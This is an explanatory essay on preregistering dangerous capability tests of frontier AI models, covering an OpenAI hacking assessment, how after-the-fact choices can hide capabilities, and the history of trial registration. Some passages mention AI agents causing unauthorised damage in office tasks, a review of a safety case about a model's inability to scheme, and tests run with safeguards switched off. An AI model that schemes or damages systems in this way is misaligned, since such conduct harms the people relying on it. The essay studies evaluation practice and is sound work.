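# Preregistering dangerous capability assessments of frontier AI models

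## What is tested, and what registering a plan means

A dangerous capability assessment tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, assess their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run assessments. Most of the tests concern chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs.

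Preregistration means recording a test plan with a trusted date before anyone knows the results. The plan states the tasks, the thresholds, the analysis and the elicitation, which is the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance. Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for two decades, but preregistering assessments of AI models is still mostly a proposal.

### One assessment from start to finish

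In August and September 2026, OpenAI tested its model GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability and published enough detail for an outsider to follow the steps in order.

An assessment begins with a threat scenario, an account of how a danger might arise and lead to severe harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies work with specialists to turn a broad worry into these scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists three for hacking: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

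The developer also needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or government says a model requires further safeguards. OpenAI's standing policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's maintainers) in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

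Testers use tasks that stand in for the threat, some more closely than others, because they can't attack a real power grid to find out what a model can do. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, testers compare a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that its developer considered safe enough to release. In a bottleneck assessment, they test for one skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique. A threat simulation covers a long stretch of the scenario from end to end. One form is an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without AI help.

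OpenAI tested Astra with both automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. One benchmark, ExploitBench, consists of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, and earns partial credit for intermediate steps. In the expert-led tests, Astra had to discover and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety, but the company barred them from giving the model ideas.

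A score depends heavily on elicitation, meaning how testers draw out what the model can do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), describes these methods of elicitation: the wording of prompts, the choice of model settings, extra training on similar tasks, ways around the model's safeguards, and scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools such as internet access. In the browser and kernel tests, OpenAI let Astra search the web and direct up to 64 subagents. Weak or insufficient elicitation, called under-elicitation, makes a score understate what the model can do, so OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound" on Astra's capabilities.

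Testers may also overestimate a model's capabilities if they tune their prompts and tools on the same tasks they later score. AISI therefore uses separate tasks for elicitation and testing. The test tasks are held out, meaning that testers don't use them until the final score.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws during training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 V8 flaws that had become public more recently (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In the browser test, it had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours.

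The developer next compares the results with the threshold. In biology, OpenAI uses what it calls "indicative thresholds". On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, for instance, the threshold is 36.4%, a score that only the top fifth of human experts reached, and Astra scored 48.44%. OpenAI gives no such number for the Critical level in cybersecurity. It weighed the benchmarks and the expert-led tests together and judged that Astra had reached the level. That judgement may well be sound, given a working attack on a current browser, but it is not a decision rule, meaning an advance statement of which results lead to which conclusion. AISI has said it is working towards such rules.

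The last step is the decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that early results could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and that the company was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold and had delayed parts of its development and release. It released the model on 3 September with stronger refusals and monitoring, and planned to initially limit access for advanced security work to a small group of testers.

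OpenAI built the second benchmark after seeing the score on the first, and changed the browser target after seeing an attack succeed. Both changes improved the evidence. Readers know about these changes because OpenAI chose to describe them. They have no earlier document they could use to check for changes OpenAI left out.

### Who runs the tests, and where the results appear

Developers see a model first and can test versions that the public never gets, including "helpful-only" versions that do not refuse dangerous requests. They publish most of their results in a system card, a document released with a new model that describes how the company tested it. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, Anthropic (2026) reported tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and cybersecurity, and concluded that the model did not exceed the capabilities of the company's most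 capable model. Since February 2026, Anthropic has also committed to risk reports, in which it estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes procedures for outside reviewers of those reports.

Government institutes test models from several companies, sometimes before release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on a practice network called Zero Energy, whose designers had planted no deliberate way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure ability alone. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 runs. In its early account, AISI called independent evaluations a snapshot and considered the science too young for them to certify a model as safe. Testing time is also short, with AISI's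 quickest automated tests taking a few days and its deepest investigations several weeks.

The rest are nonprofits and private firms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra before release, and so did Irregular, a security company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI included summaries of both organisations' findings in its system card. Outside testers depend on the access a developer grants, and the terms are in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes complaints that OpenAI's scheme for "embedded assessors" from four organisations gives them much less than the company had promised.

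Two testers can also score the same kind of test differently. A model trained to be cautious refuses some biology questions, and testers must decide how to score those refusals. OpenAI reports both an unadjusted score and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer, while SecureBio excludes refused questions from the calculation. This choice can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, where the threshold was 80%, Astra scored 63.33% unadjusted and 90% with refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treated refusals the same way in earlier system cards, so readers have no reason to suspect that it chose the method to suit Astra. With a new test, they would have no earlier practice to compare.

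All these documents are published after the testing. Some developers now sort their results by purpose. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for the evaluations behind a threshold decision and for "additional informational assessments". The division is useful, but readers cannot tell from it whether OpenAI sorted the tests before or after it saw the scores.

### Preregistration and its neighbours

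*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas et al., 2023) describes preregistration as declaring an analysis plan before carrying it out. A researcher fills in a form on a website such as OSF or AsPredicted, and the site produces a time-stamped copy. The researcher may publish the plan at once or keep it private until the work is finished. Readers can then compare the plan with the paper and see which parts the researcher had settled in advance.

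Preregistration comes from clinical trials. The US government opened a public database of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from 2005 a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless the investigators had registered them before enrolling patients. Psychologists and economists adopted preregistration later.

It is easy to confuse preregistration with four other arrangements that also put information about models or tests on record.

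A registered report is a paper that a journal or conference accepts after reviewers examine its plan, but before the researchers run the experiment. The decision to accept it therefore cannot depend on the result. Preregistration alone involves no such review, so a plan can be registered before the experiment and still be poor.

A reporting standard is a list of items that authors must cover when they write up finished work, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model had. Authors can complete every item honestly even if they chose their analysis after seeing the scores.

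A model registry lists models with details such as the developer, version and release date. A registry of test plans is a lasting collection of dated plans, and it may be public or restricted.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on severe risks, containing the capability thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first framework tied each level of capability to a set of required protections, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. A framework applies to one model after another, so its thresholds are broad. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems. A test plan would have to state how many systems, which ones, and how many attempts the model gets at each.

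In an invented example, a developer has trained a model called Heron and wants to know whether Heron can take over a company's computer network without human help.

| Document | When the authors write it | What it would record about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The year before, when Heron does not yet exist | Any model that can take over a defended company network unaided needs stricter safeguards before release |
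| Preregistered test plan | 1 March, a week before the final test | 40 held-out networks with five attempts at each; 200 hours of elicitation on 15 other networks; Heron is over the threshold if it takes over 8 or more |
| Registered report | Plan submitted the previous autumn and accepted before the test; results added in spring | The same plan with changes that reviewers asked for, such as a comparison with human hackers, and then the result, whatever it is |
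| Reporting standard | Late March, after the test | Answers to set questions about tasks, attempts, tools and scoring |
| Model registry | At release, with later updates | Heron's developer, version and release date |

A developer could use all five for the same model, but only the test plan and the registered report would let an outsider check that the figure of 8 networks was set before the score.

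Suppose Heron takes over 6 of the 40 networks, which puts it below the threshold under the testers' rule. This result is confirmatory because the testers fixed the tasks, the number of attempts and the cut-off before they saw any scores. They then read the failed attempts and notice that Heron tends to lose track of passwords it has already found. They give it a file for notes and test it on the same 40 networks again, and it takes over 11.

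The second result is exploratory, because the testers chose the analysis after seeing results. The figure of 11 may be somewhat too high, since they designed the improvement around these same networks. Ignoring it would still be reckless, because Heron did take over 11 networks, and an attacker could also think of a notes file. Preregistration obliges the testers to report both figures and make clear which one they had planned, but it does not oblige the developer to act on the lower one. For a firmer answer, the testers can register a new plan that includes the notes file and try it on networks that Heron has not yet seen.

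Testers may also depart from a registered plan if they disclose the departure. Suppose they find on the second day that two of the 40 networks contain a fault that makes them impossible to enter. They should stop scoring Heron on those two and file an amendment, a dated and explained change to the plan, that describes the fault and states whether they had already seen scores from the other 38. They should also say whether they are keeping the cut-off, since 8 successes out of 38 is slightly harder to achieve than 8 out of 40. According to Hofman and colleagues, preregistration does not necessarily stop researchers from making choices in light of their data, but it discourages them, because readers can see which choices came late.

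## How choices made after testing can hide a dangerous capability

Suppose Heron had taken over 9 of the 40 networks, above the threshold of 8, and its testers had registered no plan. They could still choose how to arrive at the published result, a freedom statisticians call "researcher degrees of freedom". According to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), ordinary decisions such as when to stop collecting data can raise a study's error rate above its stated level. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies the same freedom in the choice of model and prompt.

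| Choice | How the testers could bring Heron under the threshold |
|---|---|
| Model version | Report the score of a version trained to refuse hacking requests |
| Tasks | Discard two of the networks Heron entered as unrealistic, leaving 7 |
| Elicitation | Call the run a trial, and count an earlier one with weaker tools |
| Grader | Count a takeover only if Heron also disables the backups |
| Summary score | Report average success per attempt, not networks entered in any of five attempts |
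| Threshold | Raise the cut-off to 10 because human hackers did better than expected |
| Tests reported | Leave out the networks and publish a hacking quiz on which Heron did poorly |

A tester could give a plausible reason for every row, and some of those reasons might be right. But readers who see only the final score can't tell whether the tester had the reason before seeing the results.

The choice of summary score alone can change the result greatly. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten, it scores 10% per attempt but has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5 series give the 12-attempt figure for hacking tasks. *CT0* allows one attempt of at most five steps, and treats the 12-attempt method as inflating the score. For a danger test, counting success over several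 attempts is often more realistic, since an attacker can usually try again.

Results also depend on the grader, which in many tests is a second AI model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions, and the wording shifted the share of replies it marked harmful by up to 24.2 percentage points. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), all eight automated judges agreed on only 55.5% of replies. Both studies concern whether a reply is harmful rather than whether a model can carry out a harmful task, but a capability test with an AI grader is open to the same problem.

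### The developer's incentive

A drug company usually wants its trial to show that the drug works, so preregistration in medicine aims mainly to prevent false positives, which are reports of effects that do not exist. By convention, a statistical test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time when the drug does nothing, and a registered plan stops the company from running many tests and publishing only the one that succeeded.

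A developer that tests its own model for dangerous capabilities often hopes to find none, because a positive finding can delay a release and require expensive safeguards. The error to guard against is therefore a false negative, where the developer fails to report a capability the model has. A rule that limits false positives offers little protection against this error, and may do harm if it makes testers demand very strong evidence before reporting a danger.

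Other industries have had the same incentive. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, cites Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests and the tobacco industry's flawed research. It also cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. Merck's case shows that drug companies, too, can prefer a negative result when they test for side effects.

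*Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred* (Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues, 2019) measured this preference in animal behaviour research. Researchers who assign animals to groups at random hope that the groups do not differ in an unrelated trait such as body size. Chance alone should produce a significant difference in about 5% of studies. Chuard and colleagues examined 250 studies, and only four (1.6%) reported one. They consider selective reporting the most likely explanation, though they could not rule out that some researchers had adjusted their data or analysis until the difference disappeared.

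Developers do not always act on this incentive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, although its tests had found no definitive evidence of one. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5-Thinking. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all came to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and to rely on safeguards rather than on a lack of capability. A developer in that position gains less from a low capability score, but it has a new reason to want good results from tests of its safeguards.

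### Showing presence and showing absence

If Heron takes over a well-defended network, and the testers confirm that nobody gave it the password, they have shown that Heron can take over such a network. This holds even if the plan did not list that network, or if the testers needed a hundred tries to find the right prompt. Astra's attack on the browser was good evidence for the same reason, even though OpenAI changed the target partway through. A single success does not show how often the model would succeed, so testers still need repeated runs to assess a threshold defined as a success rate.

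Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, so a failure doesn't show that the model lacks a capability. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts. Testers who stopped after the first result would have published an accurate score that badly understated what the model could do.

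A claim that a model lacks a capability therefore depends on which tools the testers tried, how long they tried them, and why they stopped. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers can make a narrower claim about human misuse if they search better than any attacker would, even if they don't find everything the model can do. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that current evaluations fell well short of this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise described tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

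A long list of failed tests can also make a search look broader than it was. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model lacked the abilities needed to scheme against its developers. The argument relied on 11 tests of situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances. The reviewers found that nine of them essentially tested whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its task. A model that misses this once may well miss it nine times, so nine failures are not much stronger evidence of inability than one.

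### Five runs and one threshold

Testers can also miss a capability by chance. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, the developer has set the threshold at 45%, and the model's true success rate is 50%. The model will still solve 22 tasks or fewer, and so score below the threshold, in about 24% of runs.

Suppose the testers run the whole test five times and can publish whichever run they like. The chance that all five runs reach the threshold is 0.76⁵, or about 0.25. At least one run therefore falls below the threshold about 75% of the time, and the lowest of the five scores averages about 42%. If the testers had committed beforehand to averaging all five runs, the extra runs would have improved the estimate, and the result would fall below 45% only about 6% of the time.

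These figures assume that attempts are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds of another, and that every task is equally hard. Real tests depart from both assumptions. A broken tool can spoil all five runs at once, in which case the testers do not have five separate chances. Differences in difficulty make scores vary less between runs. If the model has a 90% chance of solving each of half the tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of the rest, a single run falls below the threshold about 12% of the time, and at least one of five does so about 46% of the time.

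*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how much AI agents vary from run to run. The study gave them office tasks in a simulated company and reset the database before each run to keep the runs independent. It looked for unauthorised damage, not dangerous capabilities, but the statistical problem is the same. No agent caused damage on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task in which damage occurred at least once, a single run would have missed it 80% of the time. A preregistered check on new models gave 57.5%, but Khurdi reports that it included too few combinations (five) to confirm the finding.

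The 50-task example also shows why medicine's usual limit on false positives is poorly suited to dangerous capability assessments. Suppose the testers report a danger only if a model with a true success rate of exactly 45% would score at least as high no more than 5% of the time. The model being tested would then have to solve at least 29 of the 50 tasks. With its true rate of 50%, it does so in about 16% of runs, so the testers miss the capability 84% of the time. Preregistering that rule would make the testers' standard visible, but improving the standard requires choosing a better threshold and decision rule.

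### Selective testing on a commercial leaderboard

The best-documented case of selective testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks general-purpose models. Visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous replies and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Companies want high ratings, so selective testing there biases scores upward, whereas the concern in dangerous capability tests is that it would bias them downward.

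In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some companies had tested several private variants of a model and could choose to publish only the best. In comparisons they collected between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

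Singh and colleagues could not see how those variants had scored, so they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the company where several of the researchers worked. They entered two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The explanation is the same as in the five-run example. On average, the highest of several noisy scores is higher than any one chosen beforehand, and the lowest is lower.

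Arena disputes the size of the effect and the charge of secrecy in *Our response*. It says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use them. It estimates that a company testing 50 variants gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage fades as new votes arrive. It also notes that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. The overlap is consistent with Singh and colleagues' argument, since choosing the higher of two scores that differ only by luck still raises the published score. Arena's point about new votes is stronger, but a danger test in a system card does not usually have a continuing supply of new data to correct it.

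Meta also chose which version of the model to enter. The Decoder reports that the company acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the leaderboard, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse.

### What researchers have found in danger tests

Researchers have documented incomplete reports of danger tests, and scores that depend heavily on the testers' choices, but this evidence doesn't show that a developer published the lowest of several results. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that the kind of selective testing seen on general benchmarks might arise "in a safety context" in future.

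One important choice is whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what developers had published. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave results only with safeguards on. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, and did not report results for the safeguarded versions. OpenAI reported both kinds of results for o1. Outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards on, perhaps because developers gave them access only to those versions.

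Bowen and colleagues then tested four models. To estimate what each model knew, they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were mild enough that the models almost never refused. To measure willingness to help, they used 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with 10–15% of the dangerous requests, so a report based on refusals would have made them look about equally safe. But o1 scored 70–75% on the knowledge questions, while Gemini scored about 45%. This difference matters if someone gets around the safeguards or steals the model. The test was small, and the mild questions only approximate how a model would perform without safeguards. Testing practice has also improved in places. For example, AISI switched off Astra's cyber safeguards in 2026.

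Other comparisons show how elicitation and scoring can change a result. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On part of another research benchmark, Anthropic got 0.21 from one of its Claude models, and the nonprofit evaluator METR got 0.51 from the same model, although Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman calls these examples "cherry-picked", so they don't show how often scores differ this much. DeepMind's correction also made its model look more capable, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to hide a danger.

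The format of the questions can have a similar effect. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared reports on three models. OpenAI had given o3 a virology test in which each question had one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder version that asked for every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version had concealed an improvement. SecureBio's recommendation to use the harder version came after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. None of the three reports stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions.

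Developers also change thresholds, though the evidence here concerns safety frameworks, not individual tests. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks. By a strict standard, the developers' own accounts did not identify 64% of the material changes. Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for accelerating AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. AI models did much of the classification, and no second person checked it independently. Zhu does not infer a motive or show that any developer changed a threshold because of a test score.

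Researchers can make all of these choices in good faith. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) restates a well-known statistical argument that a result can mislead even when researchers ran only one test, if they chose that test after seeing the data. Chuard and colleagues similarly note that researchers may unconsciously adjust an analysis towards a welcome result. OpenAI was right to question Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but a low score deserves the same suspicion, because it may reflect under-elicitation. Testers who investigate only the alarming scores will tend to underestimate their models' capabilities, even if every investigation is honest.

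## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

In September 2004, the editors of 11 medical journals, including *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a rule against publishing unregistered trials. The editors, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), wrote in their joint statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, that results which threaten financial interests were particularly likely to stay unpublished. *Registering transparency*, a history of the World Health Organization's registry platform, treats 2004 as the turning point for trial registration, partly because of that year's lawsuits over the antidepressant Paxil.

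The rule covered trials that began enrolling patients after 1 July 2005, and investigators had to register them at or before the start of enrolment. Investigators had until 13 September to register trials already under way. The editors exempted early trials that study toxicity or how the body processes a drug. They accepted any registry that was free to read, searchable, open to every investigator and run by a non-profit body, and that had some way to check its entries. At the time they knew of only one that qualified, ClinicalTrials.gov. They expected companies to object that registration would cause delays and reveal their research plans to competitors, and answered that greater public confidence would make up for those drawbacks.

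De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, list the 20 items that a trial record must contain. Many are administrative, such as the funder, the sponsor and a contact person. The rest describe the trial: the condition, the treatment and its duration, who may take part, the type of comparison, the planned number of participants, and the outcomes. The primary outcome is the measurement the trial was mainly designed to evaluate, and the record must say when investigators will take it, for example "blood pressure at 12 months". A complete record does not have to specify the statistical analysis. Some companies had been entering "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, and the editors warned that they would treat such records as inadequate.

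Monthly registrations in Japan's main registry peaked around the September 2005 deadline, and *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* cites the editors' announcement as the most important reason. Registrations then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years.

A US law of 2007 then extended registration to more kinds of trial and required summary results, including harmful side effects. According to Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials* (2019), it also allowed the government to withhold research grants and fine offenders up to $10,000 a day. Official deadlines can be looser than the journals' rule. Georgia Tech's *ClinicalTrial.gov Requirements* explains that the US National Institutes of Health allows registration up to 21 days after the first participant enrols.

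Registration could make unreported studies visible, expose outcomes that researchers changed between the plan and the paper, and improve a study's design if reviewers see the plan early enough.

### Studies that nobody reported

A registry lets doctors count the trials that have gone unreported, because it shows which trials took place. An internal analysis by the US drug regulator, the FDA, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that US law very probably requires to be reported, according to Clinical Trials Arena. TranspariMED, which campaigns for trial reporting, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The group blames a badly written law, which forces the FDA to study each trial's files to decide whether the law applies.

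Neither figure shows whether registration made investigators report more often, because nobody has a comparable count for unregistered trials. Both counts do give regulators a list of people to contact. On 30 March 2026 the FDA (2026) messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about missing results, but it has been slower to punish anyone. RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, found no fines for missing results in the previous five years, and TranspariMED counted eight warning letters and no fines at all. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent further letters to two companies in October.

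Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, asks what an editor should do with a finished trial that nobody registered. Journal rules require the editor to reject it, though they are meant to get every trial reported. Losing that report makes sense only as a deterrent that persuades other investigators to register in time.

### Outcomes that change between plan and paper

Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones without telling readers. It matters because most trials measure many outcomes. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures 13 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Investigators who can choose their primary outcome afterwards will have a significant result to report about half the time. Outcomes in real trials tend to be related, which lowers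 the figure.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

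The study's main weakness is that registration coincided exactly with the date of publication, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one alternative, that later trials had compared new drugs with stronger treatments, because about 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo. They could not rule out that better ordinary care had made further improvement harder. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the decline.

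The break also comes five years before the journals' rule, so the study does not test that rule. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether investigators had registered before publication, which is a weaker test than checking whether they had registered before the trial began. They list 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so many investigators probably registered when their trials were well under way.

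Kaplan and Irvin's better evidence comes from within the later group, where investigators in 12 of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in nearly half of the trials. This shows how much room earlier investigators had to switch outcomes, though it doesn't prove that they did.

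Registration lets outsiders check for switching directly. A 2015 review of 27 such checks found that, in the median check, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the checks also looked at the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in half of the trials. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) also tried to correct the errors as they appeared. They compared each of the 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 with the latest plan from before the trial began. They used the published protocol, which is a trial's full plan, where they could find one, and otherwise the registry entry.

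Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). They counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's authors had disclosed it. By that standard, the papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. The papers also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but after an average delay of 150 days. Only one trial received a formal correction to its outcomes.

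The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* disputed the premise, arguing that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". The point is fair, but it does not answer the complaint, because the reporting standard for trials (CONSORT) lets authors change outcomes as long as they say so. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, which they called outdated or vague. But none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial, so readers could not have made the comparison the editors recommended.

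Goldacre and colleagues did not assess motives or whether a discrepancy changed a trial's conclusion, and many discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes. They had no unregistered trials for comparison, so they could not measure whether registration had reduced switching. They saw little sign of a strong improvement since 2005, though they found missing primary outcomes in 19% of trials, lower than the median in the earlier review.

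Psychologists have had similar trouble. From 2015 the journal *Psychological Science* gave a badge to papers with a preregistered plan, but nobody at the journal reviewed the plans. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) collected all 23 papers that had earned the badge by November 2017, along with their 38 plans. They excluded 11 plans before comparing the plans with the papers, four because they could not find the final plan or tell which document it was, and seven because the plans lacked basic details such as the analysis or the sample size.

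Of the 27 studies that remained, two followed the plan in every respect and one disclosed all its departures. The other 24 each had at least one departure that the authors had not fully disclosed, most often in the analysis or in the rules for excluding participants. Some departures were harmless. For example, one team planned to test 80 children, tested 81 by mistake, and disclosed the error. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they had left out steps they considered standard, such as removing duplicate internet addresses.

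When a plan was too vague to contradict the paper, Claesen and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so papers with the vaguest plans could appear to follow them most closely. They do not treat departures from the plans as evidence of manipulation. Their sample is small, comes from one journal and dates from the first years of preregistration in psychology. They cite a later review of 20 gambling studies, 65% of which had undisclosed departures, although plans became more specific and authors followed them more closely between 2017 and 2020.

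### Review before the results are known

Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results, which makes them a test of early review. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared all 71 registered reports published in psychology by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

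The 96% success rate for ordinary papers is hard to believe. Scheel notes in *Positive result rates in psychology* that psychology studies are known for low statistical power, meaning a low chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a typical study had 50% power, only about half would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. The 96% rate therefore suggests that many failures went unpublished or that authors adjusted their analyses until they got positive results.

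It is less clear how much of the gap registered reports themselves produced. Researchers choose the format and may do so for hypotheses they doubt. Many also use it to replicate earlier studies. In a preprint of their paper, Scheel and colleagues report that leaving out direct replications raised the share of positive results only to 50%, so replications account for little of the gap. The format also combines early review with guaranteed publication, and the comparison does not show which matters more.

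Ordinary preregistration, without the guarantee, has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2024) compared 193 psychology studies that had won a preregistration prize or badge with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. The researchers expected fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors in the preregistered group, but found none of these differences.

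Two earlier comparisons that van den Akker and colleagues describe did find fewer positive results with preregistration. Schäfer and Schwarz reported 64% with preregistration and 79% without, and Toth and colleagues reported 48% and 66%. Both counted registered reports among the preregistered studies, which may explain part of the difference. But Schäfer and Schwarz also found that effects in ordinary preregistered papers were nearly as small as those in registered reports, so the guarantee of publication that comes with a registered report is unlikely to explain all of it. In all of these studies, authors chose whether to preregister, and careful researchers may have done so more often.

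Parapsychology is an unusual test of registration because most scientists doubt that its effects exist. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) describes an early form of registered report that parapsychologists used long before mainstream psychologists did. Those reports also contained fewer significant results than traditional articles.

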